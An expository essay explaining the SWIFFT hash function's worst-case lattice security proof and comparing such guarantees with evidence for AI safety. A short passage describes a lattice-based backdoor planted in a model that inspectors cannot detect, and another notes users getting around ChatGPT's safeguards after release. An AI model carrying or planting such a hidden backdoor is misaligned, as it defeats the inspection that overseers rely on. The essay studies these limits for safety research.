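# Security proofs from worst-case lattice problems as a model for long-lived AI safety guarantees

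## What a security proof promises and what an AI safety claim needs

In cryptography, a security proof shows that anyone who can break a system can also solve a particular mathematical problem, so if nobody can solve the problem, nobody can break the system. *SWIFFT* (Lyubashevsky, Micciancio and colleagues, 2008) gives a proof of this kind for the hash function of the same name. It ties attacks on the function to the problem of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in space.

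AI safety researchers try to ensure that AI systems reliably avoid harmful or dangerous behavior, and most of their evidence comes from testing. A cryptographer can say that anyone who breaks a scheme has also solved a particular mathematical problem. Could anyone make a similar claim about an AI system, and would it still hold in thirty years? Answering this requires both the literature on lattices and proofs and the literature on what counts as adequate evidence that an AI system is safe.

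### Lattices and short vectors

Suppose two arrows start at the origin, one ending at (5, 2) and the other at (6, 3). Adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of these arrows gives a regular grid of points called a lattice. The two arrows are a basis of the lattice, which has many other bases. For example, the arrows to (1, 1) and (2, −1) give exactly the same points. *Lattice-based Cryptography* (Micciancio and Regev, 2008) defines a lattice in n dimensions as the set of all sums x₁b₁ + … + xₙbₙ, where the b's are n linearly independent vectors and the x's are integers.

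The shortest vector problem is to find, given a basis, the shortest arrow from the origin to any other lattice point. The two basis arrows above are about 5.4 and 6.7 units long. Their difference, (1, 1), is about 1.4 units long, and no nonzero arrow in this lattice is shorter. *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* (Bennett, 2022) includes a similar picture, in which the short vector is also the difference of two longer ones.

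Cryptographers mostly use an approximate version of the problem, in which any nonzero vector counts as a solution if its length is at most a stated multiple of the shortest vector's length. With a factor of 2, the arrow to (2, −1), which is about 2.2 units long, passes, and the arrow to (3, 0), which is 3 units long, fails.

In two dimensions you can solve the problem by looking at a drawing, but it gets much harder as the dimension grows. Trying only the multiples −1, 0 and 1 of each basis vector gives 9 combinations in two dimensions and about 5 × 10^47 in 100. Cleverer methods have to trade accuracy against speed. The LLL algorithm of 1982 is fast, but it guarantees only an approximation factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. When Bennett surveyed the fastest practical methods for the exact problem, they took roughly 2^(0.292n) steps in n dimensions on ordinary computers,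 so every ten extra dimensions multiplied the work by more than seven.

### Hash functions, collisions and reductions

A hash function turns an input into a short, fixed-length output that serves as a fingerprint. The main version of SWIFFT takes 1,024 bits and returns roughly 512 bits' worth of output. There are far more inputs than outputs, so some different inputs must share an output. Such a pair is called a collision. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find a collision, even though enormous numbers of them exist.

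A guarantee covers only the failure it defines. In November 2026, Anthropic was about to publish a paper on lattice problems, and Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew of it in advance, tweeted a hash of the title. This hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, would let him prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it in the meantime. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts how Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models by guessing every plausible wording. Nobody had found a collision, and Hoskinson was still bound to the one title. But the title was no longer secret, because collision resistance does not hide an input that outsiders can guess.

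Theorists usually call a problem hard if no feasible method solves every instance of it. This is worst-case hardness, and a problem can have it even if most of its instances are easy. Cryptography draws keys and functions at random, so it needs average-case hardness, which means that nearly every random instance is hard. Peikert (2016) points out in *A Decade of Lattice Cryptography* that problems that look hard in the worst case often turn out to be easier on average. Graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours match, is a standard example of worst-case hardness, but *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) lists it among the problems with no average-case guarantee.

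In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that certain random problems are hard on average as long as related lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Micciancio and Regev note that a method that breaks a system with this type of proof would solve every instance of the underlying lattice problem, while a method that breaks a factoring-based system might factor only numbers of one particular kind.

A reduction makes the connection by turning any method of breaking the system into a method of solving the named problem. It proves that if someone can find collisions, someone can find short vectors. The security guarantee is the contrapositive, that if nobody can find short vectors, nobody can find collisions. This guarantee depends on the hardness assumption that nobody can find short vectors, which remains unproven. The reduction does not prove the converse either. A fast method for finding short vectors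 would remove the reason for trusting SWIFFT, but it would not necessarily produce collisions.

### Growth rates, actual sizes and quantum computers

Proofs like SWIFFT's give asymptotic security. They describe how the number of operations an attack needs grows as designers scale the system up, but they don't give that number for any particular size. Concrete security is an estimate of that number at the size actually used. Bennett shows how much security depends on the growth rate. If the best algorithm for the shortest vector problem in n dimensions takes 2^(0.265n) steps, many real lattice systems are secure. If it takes 2^(n/20) steps, they are insecure at their current sizes, and if it takes 2^√n steps, they are effectively broken. In 1,000 dimensions, these formulas give about 2^265, 2^50 and 2^32 steps.

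An asymptotic result can also change nothing in practice. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow as the puzzles get larger. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm that attains the main bound simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Lyubashevsky and colleagues similarly caution that their own theorem does not rule out attacks on specific parameter choices.

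The attacker's machine matters too. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors large numbers efficiently, so a big enough quantum computer would break the older systems that depend on factoring. Lattice problems seemed to resist. Micciancio and Regev conjectured in 2008 that no polynomial-time algorithm, classical or quantum, approximates them to within polynomial factors. (A polynomial is a fixed power of the dimension, such as n².)

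That confidence now depends on the type of lattice. Efficient systems, including SWIFFT, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. An ideal lattice comes from a ring of polynomials, and a module lattice combines several such components. The number of components is the module lattice's rank. Unstructured lattices lack this algebraic structure and give slower systems. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems over the kind of ring that SWIFFT uses. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more computing resources than older attacks to break current encryption standards. It also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured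 lattices.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee that works by reduction has five parts. SWIFFT supplies them as follows.

| Part | In SWIFFT |
|---|---|
| Defined failure | Someone finds two different inputs with the same output. |
| Class of attackers | Every algorithm that runs in feasible time, including one that succeeds on only a small but noticeable share of functions. |
| Distribution of instances | The designer draws the function's fixed coefficients uniformly at random. |
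| Reduction | Any such collision finder yields an algorithm that always finds a short nonzero vector in any ideal lattice over the integer polynomials modulo αⁿ + 1. |
| Hardness assumption | No feasible algorithm finds such vectors in all of these lattices as n grows. |

The designer writes down the first three parts, and the fourth is a theorem. Only the fifth is a conjecture, and any mathematician can test it by looking for a better algorithm. The guarantee is attractive largely because it concentrates doubt in one short, public statement.

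The other parts still need checking. Lyubashevsky and colleagues warn that the random draw requires trusted randomness, because someone free to pick the coefficients might embed a backdoor. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to generate and test attacks on published cryptographic constructions. Eight of the constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. In one recurring pattern, a random distribution differed from the stated one. The flaws lay one level above the hardness assumptions, so a well-studied assumption had not protected the systems built on it.

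### Three kinds of AI safety claim

Claims about AI systems differ in how many of the table's entries they could fill. The narrowest kind is that a specific model, with specific learned parameters, produced a given output from a given input. Failure is easy to define, because the claim is false if the model does not compute that output from that input. Cryptography can address this kind of claim directly, but the claim can be true even when the output is harmful.

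A second kind concerns behaviour on a known range of inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. It concludes that the failure rate in the same operating conditions is probably below one per million miles. The support for that conclusion is modest, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of finishing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

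Such evidence resembles an average-case statement because it describes draws from a distribution, but an adversary does not draw inputs at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, and that users still got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

The broadest claims concern behaviour in an open world, for example that the system never takes an action that harms a person. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proving this would require a safety specification built from formal definitions of harm and causation. It would also require a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Any proof then holds relative to the specification and the model. SWIFFT needs neither, because a collision is a fact about strings of bits that anyone can check in microseconds.

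Even with good definitions, hardness protects only against failures that somebody must search for. SWIFFT covers accidents separately, without any unproven assumption. For any two inputs fixed in advance, the chance that a randomly drawn function sends them to the same output is about 1 in 2^512. An AI system may do harm with no attacker present, so a claim about its behaviour would have to show both that accidents are rare and that deliberate attacks are infeasible. The hardness of a lattice problem is relevant only to the deliberate attacks.

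### What "for decades" adds

A guarantee that must last thirty years has to withstand attackers who do not exist yet. The November 2026 result shows how this differs from being secure today. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic said its "long-term confidence" in two encryption standards had fallen, although the finding posed no practical threat to current systems. The result changed nothing for a message that loses its value in a week, but it made the margin less certain for records that must stay secret until 2056.

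Cryptographers respond to this partly with maintenance, and their advice does not assume that a proof settles a scheme's security for decades. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of the standards to change nothing now but to prepare for new key sizes or algorithms. CIRG recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

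A system's surroundings also change, but this has little effect on SWIFFT, because its inputs are strings of bits and the designer makes the random draw once. Testing an AI system relies on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this assumption to fail over long periods, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. In their smaller-scale driving example, the million safe miles may no longer support the claim if people start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

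An AI model can also change after the proof, because someone can train a copy further or connect it to new tools. The proof does not extend to the altered copy unless the guarantee covers such changes from the start. SWIFFT does not have this problem, since every copy is the same function and the theorem applies to it unchanged. Replacement, the cryptographers' remedy, is also weaker for AI models, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people hold.

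### Work that connects lattices with AI safety

A limited search of research preprints found no work that derives a claim about an AI system's behaviour from the hardness of a lattice problem. The nearest result is *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), which describes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, that resists manipulated inputs unless the attacker can break standard cryptographic assumptions. The construction modifies a natural learning problem, and the paper leaves open whether the same can work for an unmodified problem, such as image classification. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) had proved strong barriers to this kind of protection, in the form of polynomial-time attacks against a broad class of learning systems.

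*Governable AI* (2025) gives a formal proof that every command an AI system issues will be acceptable once a separate module has checked and corrected it. One premise is that hash functions are collision-free, meaning that equal outputs imply equal inputs. No function that compresses its input satisfies this, so the premise would have to be weakened to the claim that no feasible search finds a collision. With a lattice-based hash function, that claim could then rest on the hardness of a lattice problem. The safety of the commands, however, depends on a separate premise that lattice hardness does not support, namely that some rule makes every command acceptable in every state.

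Other work uses hardness to prove limits on learning and inspection. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) uses lattice problems to show the difficulty of a basic task, finding the best flat boundary between two classes of data when no boundary fits perfectly. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) proves related limits for data with a bell-curve distribution. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a task for which a highly robust classifier exists, but which no efficient algorithm can learn if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

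Lattice hardness can also protect an attacker. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) concerns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model, that even an inspector with full access to the model cannot feasibly detect if a lattice-based assumption holds. The mathematics is close to that behind SWIFFT, but here the inspector faces the hard problem, whereas a safety guarantee would need the attacker to face it.

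## The proof that SWIFFT collisions are as hard as lattice problems

SWIFFT's proof came out of about ten years of work on the short integer solution problem, or SIS. An instance of SIS is a table of random whole numbers modulo q, with n rows and m columns. A solution is a list of m small integers, not all zero, such that multiplying each column by its integer and adding the results gives zero modulo q in every row. For example, if q = 17 and the table is the single row (3, 4, 7), then (1, 1, −1) is a solution because 3 + 4 − 7 = 0. If the integers could be any size, SIS would be easy to solve with linear algebra.

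### From Ajtai's theorem to SWIFFT

*Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems* (Ajtai, 1998) gives the full statement of Ajtai's 1996 theorem, which links random SIS instances to the hardest lattices. Suppose an efficient algorithm, given a random instance, finds a solution of length at most n with probability at least one half. Then another efficient algorithm, given any n-dimensional lattice, almost always finds a basis whose longest vector is within a factor n^c of the shortest possible, where c is a fixed constant. The first algorithm can succeed much less than half the time, because a lower success rate only makes the second slower.

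Ajtai used the theorem to build a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a random output. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi showed in *Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems* that essentially the same function is collision resistant. The function hashes a string of m bits by adding the columns where the string has a 1. If two different strings have the same hash, their difference is a list of −1s, 0s and 1s that solves SIS. In the small example, 110 and 001 both hash to 7, and subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 1, −1).

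This function had two weaknesses. Its description is a full table of numbers whose size grows at least as fast as n². Its security proof also had a very large approximation factor: for one sample choice of parameters, Goldreich and colleagues could show only that collisions are as hard as approximating lattice problems to within n^13. In 100 dimensions that factor is 10^26, while the LLL algorithm always gets within about 10^15. The theorem therefore gives no security guarantee for that choice until the dimension reaches about 200.

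Daniele Micciancio addressed the first weakness in 2002 with cyclic lattices, in which moving a vector's last coordinate to the front always gives another lattice vector. One column then determines a whole block of the table, so the description shrinks to roughly n numbers. But Micciancio proved only that the function was one-way. In 2004, Micciancio and Oded Regev addressed the second weakness by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which reduced the factor for unstructured lattices to about n.

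Two teams then independently combined these advances, Peikert and Rosen in *Efficient Collision-Resistant Hashing from Worst-Case Assumptions on Cyclic Lattices* (2005) and Lyubashevsky and Micciancio in *Generalized compact knapsacks are collision resistant* (2006). The table follows Peikert and Rosen's comparison. It ignores logarithmic factors, and ε stands for any positive constant.

| Result | What it proves | Lattices covered | Size of description | Approximation factor |
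|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajtai, 1996 | Collision resistance, as others noticed | All | n² | A fixed power of n |
| Micciancio, 2002 | One-wayness | Cyclic | n | n^(1+ε) |
| Micciancio and Regev, 2004 | Collision resistance | All | n² | n |
| Peikert and Rosen, 2005 | Collision resistance | Cyclic | n | n |
| Lyubashevsky and Micciancio, 2006 | Collision resistance | Ideal | n | n |

SWIFFT's four designers, who between them had written both of these papers, chose specific parameters and wrote a fast implementation, but added no new theorem. Lyubashevsky and colleagues measured SWIFFT at about 40 megabytes per second on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4, against 47 for the standard hash function SHA-256. Earlier hash functions with security proofs had been as slow as public-key encryption.

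### How SWIFFT computes a hash

SWIFFT works with polynomials in a symbol α. After every calculation, you replace αⁿ with −1 and reduce each coefficient modulo p. This leaves a polynomial with n coefficients between 0 and p − 1, and the set of these polynomials is called a ring.

To create a function, the designer draws m random polynomials a₁, …, aₘ from the ring. To hash an input of mn bits, you cut it into m blocks of n bits and read each block as a polynomial xᵢ whose coefficients are 0 or 1. The hash is the sum

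a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂ + … + aₘ·xₘ.

The main version has n = 64, m = 16 and p = 257. It maps 1,024-bit inputs to 257^64 (about 2^512) possible outputs.

A toy version with n = 4, p = 17 and m = 5 is small enough to check by hand. It takes 20 bits to one of 17⁴ = 83,521 outputs. There are 1,048,576 inputs, so on average about 12.6 of them share each output. Suppose that a₁ is 3 + 5α + 2α² + 6α³ and that the first block of the input is 1010, which stands for 1 + α². Their product is

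3 + 5α + 5α² + 11α³ + 2α⁴ + 6α⁵.

Replacing α⁴ by −1 and α⁵ by −α gives 1 − α + 5α² + 11α³. Modulo 17, the coefficients are (1, 16, 5, 11). The other four blocks are handled the same way, and the hash is the sum of all five results.

Multiplying polynomials directly is slow, so SWIFFT uses a faster method with two steps. The first is a Fourier transform, which here means evaluating each block's polynomial at the n numbers whose nth power is −1 modulo p. In the toy version these numbers are 2, 8, 15 and 9, and the block 1010 becomes (5, 14, 5, 14). The fast Fourier transform computes all n values in roughly n log n operations. This step loses no information, but it makes every input bit affect all n values.

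The second step is a linear combination. At each position, SWIFFT multiplies each block's value by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. At the same four points, a₁ has the values (1, 13, 4, 11), so the first block contributes (5, 12, 3, 1). These are the values of the product polynomial 1 + 16α + 5α² + 11α³ at those points. SWIFFT leaves its output in this form because converting it back would not change which inputs collide.

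Each of the 64 output equations is easy to solve separately, but solving them together is hard because the 64 values computed from a block must all come from the same 64-bit string. In the early 1990s, Claus Schnorr proposed hash functions that also used the Fourier transform, but they applied it to unrestricted numbers instead of bits, and other cryptographers broke them.

SWIFFT is still a hash function of the SIS type. Its full table has 64 rows and 1,024 columns, but 1,024 random numbers determine all 65,536 entries. An instance of the matching version of SIS, called Ring-SIS, consists of random ring elements a₁, …, aₘ. A solution consists of polynomials z₁, …, zₘ, not all zero, with small coefficients, such that the products aᵢ·zᵢ sum to zero. Subtracting one colliding input from the other gives a solution whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1.

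### Turning a collision into a short vector

The proof has to connect these random sums to the shortest vectors of particular lattices. SWIFFT's lattices come from ideals. An ideal is a set of integer polynomials, modulo αⁿ + 1, that contains the sum of any two members and the product of any member with any integer polynomial. Treating each polynomial's coefficients as coordinates turns the ideal into a lattice. For n = 4, multiplying by α turns the vector (c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃) into (−c₃, c₀, c₁, c₂), which has the same length. Repeated multiplication by α therefore turns one short vector into n linearly independent vectors of the same length.

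The core of the reduction is a procedure that takes a lattice vector and returns a nonzero lattice vector at most half as long. The procedure uses a collision finder, a hypothetical algorithm that finds collisions for randomly drawn functions.

A one-dimensional example shows how it works. The lattice consists of all multiples of 10, and the only lattice vector known so far is 1,700. Put a mark at every multiple of 100, which divides the distance into 17 parts. Then pick random lattice points, add some noise to each, and note the nearest mark:

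| Lattice point | Noise | Noisy position | Nearest mark | Number passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | −4 | 306 | 300 | 3 |
| 420 | +7 | 427 | 400 | 4 |
| 680 | +3 | 683 | 700 | 7 |

The collision finder receives 3, 4 and 7 as a random function modulo 17 and reports that 3 + 4 equals 7. The same combination of the original lattice points is 310 + 420 − 680 = 50. This is a lattice vector because sums and differences of lattice points are lattice points. It is much shorter than 1,700 because the marks cancel, leaving only the small distances between the points and their marks. If the combination of marks had come to 17 instead of 0, the procedure would have subtracted 1,700 once.

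In n dimensions, the procedure of Lyubashevsky and Micciancio runs as follows:

1. Choose m random lattice points v₁, …, vₘ from one cell of the coarser lattice that consists of all the ring multiples of g.
2. Add Gaussian noise yᵢ to each point.
3. Write each noisy point as g·wᵢ/p, up to a ring multiple of g, and round the coefficients of wᵢ to whole numbers. The result is aᵢ.
4. Give a₁, …, aₘ to the collision finder as the description of a function, and subtract one of the colliding inputs from the other to get z₁, …, zₘ.
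5. Add up the products vᵢ·zᵢ and remove a ring multiple of g, as in the example.

The collision finder works only on random functions, but the lattice is arbitrary and may be very unusual. Adding enough noise makes the function built from the lattice look random. In one dimension, if the standard deviation of the noise is half the gap between lattice points, the density of noisy points varies by about 1.4% around its average. If the standard deviation equals the gap, the density varies by only about five parts in a billion. Micciancio and Regev introduced the smoothing parameter, which measures how wide the noise must be to even out a given lattice. With noise this wide, the numbers a₁, …, aₘ are almost exactly uniform for any lattice, so a collision finder that often succeeds on random functions must succeed about as often on this function.

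Ajtai's original proof used no Gaussian noise. As Goldreich and colleagues explain, the proof divides a nearly cubic region into qⁿ cells, picks random lattice points, and uses the address of each point's cell as a column of the table. The addresses look random only if every cell holds about the same number of lattice points, so the cells must be much larger than the gaps in the lattice.

The noise also keeps the final answer from always being zero, which would be useless. In the example, the noisy position 306 might have come from 310 with noise of −4 or from 300 with noise of +6. The collision finder receives only the number 3 in both cases, but the final answer is 50 in the first and 40 in the second. A collision finder therefore cannot make the answer zero every time. In Peikert and Rosen's version, at least a quarter of the collisions lead to a nonzero vector that is short enough. When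 a run fails, the procedure starts again with fresh random points.

Each success at least halves the length of g, and the reduction then repeats the procedure with the shorter vector. It must eventually stop, because the noise has to be wide enough to blur the lattice but narrow enough to keep the answer below half the length of g. In the proof by Lyubashevsky and Micciancio, with SWIFFT's ring and binary inputs, a width of 3√n log n times the length of the shortest vector is enough to blur the lattice. To keep the answer short enough, the proof sets the width to g's length divided by 24m√n log n. Both conditions can hold as long as g is more than 72mn log² n times as long as the shortest vector. Below this limit, which is the approximation factor, the proof no longer guarantees any improvement.

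### The exact guarantee

Lyubashevsky, Micciancio and colleagues (2006), in *Provably Secure FFT Hashing*, state the theorem for SWIFFT's ring. For binary inputs, it has the following parts:

- **Conditions:** n is a power of 2, and p is greater than 6mn^1.5 log n.
- **Hypothesis:** An efficient algorithm, given uniformly random a₁, …, aₘ, finds a collision with non-negligible probability.
- **Conclusion:** For any lattice that comes from an ideal of the integer polynomials modulo αⁿ + 1, an efficient algorithm finds a nonzero vector at most 72mn log² n times as long as the shortest one. The length of a vector here means its largest coordinate, ignoring signs.

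"Efficient" means that the running time is at most a fixed power of n. "Non-negligible" means that the probability does not fall faster than every fixed power of 1/n.

The word "any" makes this a strong guarantee, because a collision finder that worked on only one function in a thousand would still yield a method for solving the problem on every lattice in the family. The function is secure as long as each efficient method fails on some of these lattices as n grows. Those lattices can differ from one method to another, and nobody has to identify them.

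The SWIFFT proof covers only ideal lattices of this one kind, whereas Ajtai's theorem covers all lattices, so SWIFFT needs a stronger assumption. Lyubashevsky and colleagues considered it reasonable in 2008 because the best algorithms they knew gained nothing from the extra structure of ideal lattices, but that judgment has since been challenged.

The theorem is also about functions drawn at random. For any fixed function, there is a very short program that prints a collision already written into it. This program exists even if nobody knows how to write it, so a theorem of this kind cannot rule out an efficient algorithm that breaks one particular function.

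SWIFFT's parameters do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. With n = 64 and m = 16, the theorem requires p to be greater than 200,000, but SWIFFT uses p = 257. The designers chose a small p for speed, and they had already acknowledged in their 2006 paper that with a small enough modulus they "would no longer know how to provide a proof of security." In the slides for their 2008 talk, Lyubashevsky and colleagues describe the proof as "meaningful only for large parameters". They rely on the proof to show that the design is sound, and they use a separate study of known attacks to justify the parameters.

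### Why the ring uses αⁿ + 1

The proof does not cover SWIFFT's actual parameters. The best evidence that it is still useful comes from functions that look almost the same as SWIFFT but have no such proof.

Micciancio's 2002 function replaces αⁿ with 1, while SWIFFT replaces it with −1. Peikert and Rosen showed that collisions in Micciancio's function are easy to find, as did Lyubashevsky and Micciancio.

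The toy version shows why. Multiplying a₁ = 3 + 5α + 2α² + 6α³ by the all-one block 1 + α + α² + α³ modulo α⁴ − 1 gives (16, 16, 16, 16), because every coefficient of the product is the sum of the coefficients of a₁. The other multipliers also give products with four equal coefficients. An input made only of all-zero and all-one blocks therefore has an output with four equal coefficients, and only 17 such outputs exist. Five blocks give 2⁵ = 32 such inputs, so at least two of them collide.

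For instance, suppose the coefficients of the five multipliers add up to 16, 4, 9, 12 and 3. Filling only the first two blocks with ones gives 16 + 4 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. Filling only the fifth block with ones also gives 3, so both inputs hash to (3, 3, 3, 3). With the full-size parameters, 65,536 such inputs share at most 257 outputs, and a computer can find a collision in time proportional to the length of the input.

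The pattern disappears modulo α⁴ + 1. The product of a₁ and the all-one block is now (7, 0, 4, 16), and other choices of a₁ can give any of the 83,521 possible values. If the designer draws the multipliers at random, the chance that at least two of the 32 special inputs collide is less than 0.6%.

The difference is that α⁴ − 1 factors into (α − 1)(α + 1)(α² + 1), while α⁴ + 1 is irreducible, meaning that it is not a product of lower-degree polynomials with integer coefficients. αⁿ + 1 is irreducible exactly when n is a power of 2. The reduction needs this property to get n linearly independent vectors from a single short vector. Shifting the vector (1, 1, …, 1) modulo αⁿ − 1 only gives the same vector again. Given one of the easy collisions, the reduction returns a vector whose coordinates are all equal. Such vectors are easy to find in a cyclic lattice by computing a greatest common divisor,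 so the collision gives no new information about the lattice.

Peikert and Rosen repaired the function by keeping αⁿ − 1 but requiring n to be prime and the coefficients of each input block to add up to zero, which rules out the all-one block. Lyubashevsky and Micciancio switched to irreducible polynomials, and SWIFFT follows their approach with αⁿ + 1. Modulo p, this polynomial splits into n linear factors, and the fast Fourier transform depends on this. The proof still works because the difference between two colliding inputs has such small coefficients that it remains a nonzero polynomial over the integers, where αⁿ + 1 does not factor.

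A second example is LASH, a hash function that another group presented at a workshop in 2006. Its compression function, which shortens the input, also uses a table built from shifted copies of one list of numbers. LASH's designers assumed this function was collision resistant but had no reduction to support this. Lyubashevsky and colleagues found that the all-zero and all-one inputs collide whenever the numbers in the list sum to a multiple of 256, which happens for one in 256 random lists. Their attack breaks the compression function but not the complete LASH hash, which other researchers attacked by different means.

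In both cases, the flaw was in the function's algebraic structure and would have remained at any size. The proof rules out flaws of this type in SWIFFT's general design, unless short vectors in ideal lattices are easy to find.

### Properties that need no assumption

SWIFFT's protection against accidental collisions is one of three properties that Lyubashevsky and colleagues list as needing no unproven assumption:

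- **Universal hashing:** Two different inputs fixed in advance collide with a chance of one divided by the number of outputs.
- **Regularity:** For all but a negligible share of the functions, a uniformly random input gives an almost uniformly random output.
- **Randomness extraction:** The output is still almost uniform if the input comes from an uneven distribution, provided that the input is unpredictable enough.

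The first property holds exactly in the toy version, where the chance is 1 in 83,521. At full size it holds for typical pairs of inputs, but it is slightly too strong as a statement about every pair. The number 42 is one of the 64 points at which SWIFFT evaluates its polynomials, and modulo 257

1 + 42^24 + 42^43 = 1 + 8 − 9 = 0.

If an input's only 1s are the coefficients of 1, α^24 and α^43 in one block, its output evaluated at 42 is zero for every function in the family. The all-zero input's output is also zero there, so the two inputs are at least 257 times as likely to collide as the stated rule implies.

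Collisions remain very unlikely even in the exceptional cases. If two inputs differ in some block, the product of that difference's values at the 64 complex roots of α^64 + 1 is a nonzero whole number with absolute value at most 2^192. Each position where the two outputs must agree contributes a factor of 257 to this product, so there are at most 23 such positions. The chance of a collision is therefore below 1 in 2^328 for every pair of inputs fixed in advance.

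Protection against a deliberate search for collisions still depends on the hardness of the lattice problem. So do three weaker properties that follow from collision resistance: one-wayness, second-preimage resistance and target collision resistance. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a second input that collides with a given random input. In target collision resistance, the attacker must choose the first input before seeing the function.

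### What the designers do not claim

Lyubashevsky and colleagues warn that SWIFFT is not an all-purpose hash function. It is not pseudorandom, so its outputs are easy to tell apart from those of a truly random function. This is because SWIFFT is linear, in the sense that if two inputs never have a 1 in the same place, the hash of their sum is the sum of their hashes. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can test this with three queries, and a truly random function would pass about once in 2^512 attempts. The designers note that linearity could be useful in some applications.

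The designers also do not claim that SWIFFT behaves like a random oracle, an idealised public function whose outputs are completely random. SWIFFT would therefore be unsuitable for the many cryptographic protocols whose security proofs treat the hash function as a random oracle. Nor do the designers claim that finding a collision takes 2^256 operations, the most that any hash function with a 512-bit output can offer. Their slides give a target of 2^100.

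## How secure SWIFFT is at its actual size

Lyubashevsky and colleagues write that it is "still crucially important to cryptanalyze our specific parameter choices", that is, to look for attacks on the exact function they proposed. Their asymptotic proof gives no useful number for SWIFFT's strength at its actual size, n = 64, so every estimate comes from studying attacks.

### What the proof guarantees at n = 64

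With n = 64, the ideal lattices in the proof have 64 dimensions, so short vectors in them are easy to find. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (Aggarwal, Brakerski and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb from the design of an encryption scheme chosen by NIST, the US standards agency. Finding a vector within a factor n^k of the shortest one takes roughly 2^(0.29n/(2k+1)) operations. For n = 64, that is about 2^19 operations for the exact problem (k = 0) and about 2^6 for a factor of 64 (k = 1). The formula leaves out smaller factors, so the real counts are higher, but a laptop can manage them.

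In 2021, Léo Ducas, Marc Stevens and Wessel van Woerden reached 180 dimensions in the SVP Challenge, a contest for finding short vectors in random lattices, using one server with four graphics cards for about 52 days. The work falls by a factor of about seven for every ten fewer dimensions, so 64 dimensions should take well under a second.

The theorem turns a collision finder into a way to find a lattice vector at most 72mn log² n times as long as the shortest one. For SWIFFT's n and m, that factor is more than a million. The LLL algorithm does better on every 64-dimensional lattice. At a common setting, it always returns a vector at most about 13,000 times as long as the shortest. The theorem measures length by the largest coordinate, and switching to that measure raises LLL's bound by at most another factor of √64 = 8, to about 105,000. Through the theorem, a collision finder for SWIFFT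 would therefore only solve a problem that LLL already solves, so the theorem guarantees no level of security for SWIFFT. A larger modulus that met the theorem's conditions would not change this.

Suppose a designer wants the lattice problem to take 2^100 operations to solve, keeps the input twice as long as the output, and picks the smallest modulus that the theorem allows. By the rule of thumb, n = 2,048 is slightly too small and n = 4,096 is more than large enough. At n = 4,096, the hash would be about 15 kilobytes long, compared with 66 bytes for SWIFFT. This is a rough calculation, and it ignores any computation needed to run the reduction itself.

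Joel Gärtner did a full calculation of this kind for an encryption system in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions* (2023). He chose the parameters so that security followed from a worst-case reduction, taking into account the computation the reduction requires. Even after optimisation, the system needed much larger parameters than lattice systems in ordinary use.

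Theorists have improved the reductions, though the gains are small at SWIFFT's size. Aggarwal and colleagues let the reduction for hash functions from unstructured lattices run for 2^(εn) steps instead of polynomial time, where ε is any small positive constant. This lowers the approximation factor from about n to about √n, but the designer must then assume that the lattice problem takes exponential time. Ignoring constants, the improvement is a factor of √(n/log n), or about 3 at n = 64.

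### What known attacks cost

In 2008 Lyubashevsky and colleagues estimated that the best known collision attack takes at least 2^106 operations and storage for about 2^102 vectors. They estimated that inversion (finding an input for a given output) takes about 2^128 operations and a similar amount of storage.

A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would take about 2.6 million years to perform 2^106 operations. Storage is a bigger obstacle, because 2^102 vectors at 66 bytes each would fill about 10^19 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

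These figures should be discounted for a claim that has to last thirty years. If an attacker's computing power doubled every two years, it would grow about 33,000-fold in thirty years, cutting the 2.6 million years to about 80. Better algorithms could cut it further, and nobody can predict when they will be found. The 2^106 estimate is deliberately cautious, with doubtful points settled in the attacker's favour, but it covers only one family of attacks. Other attacks might need less computation.

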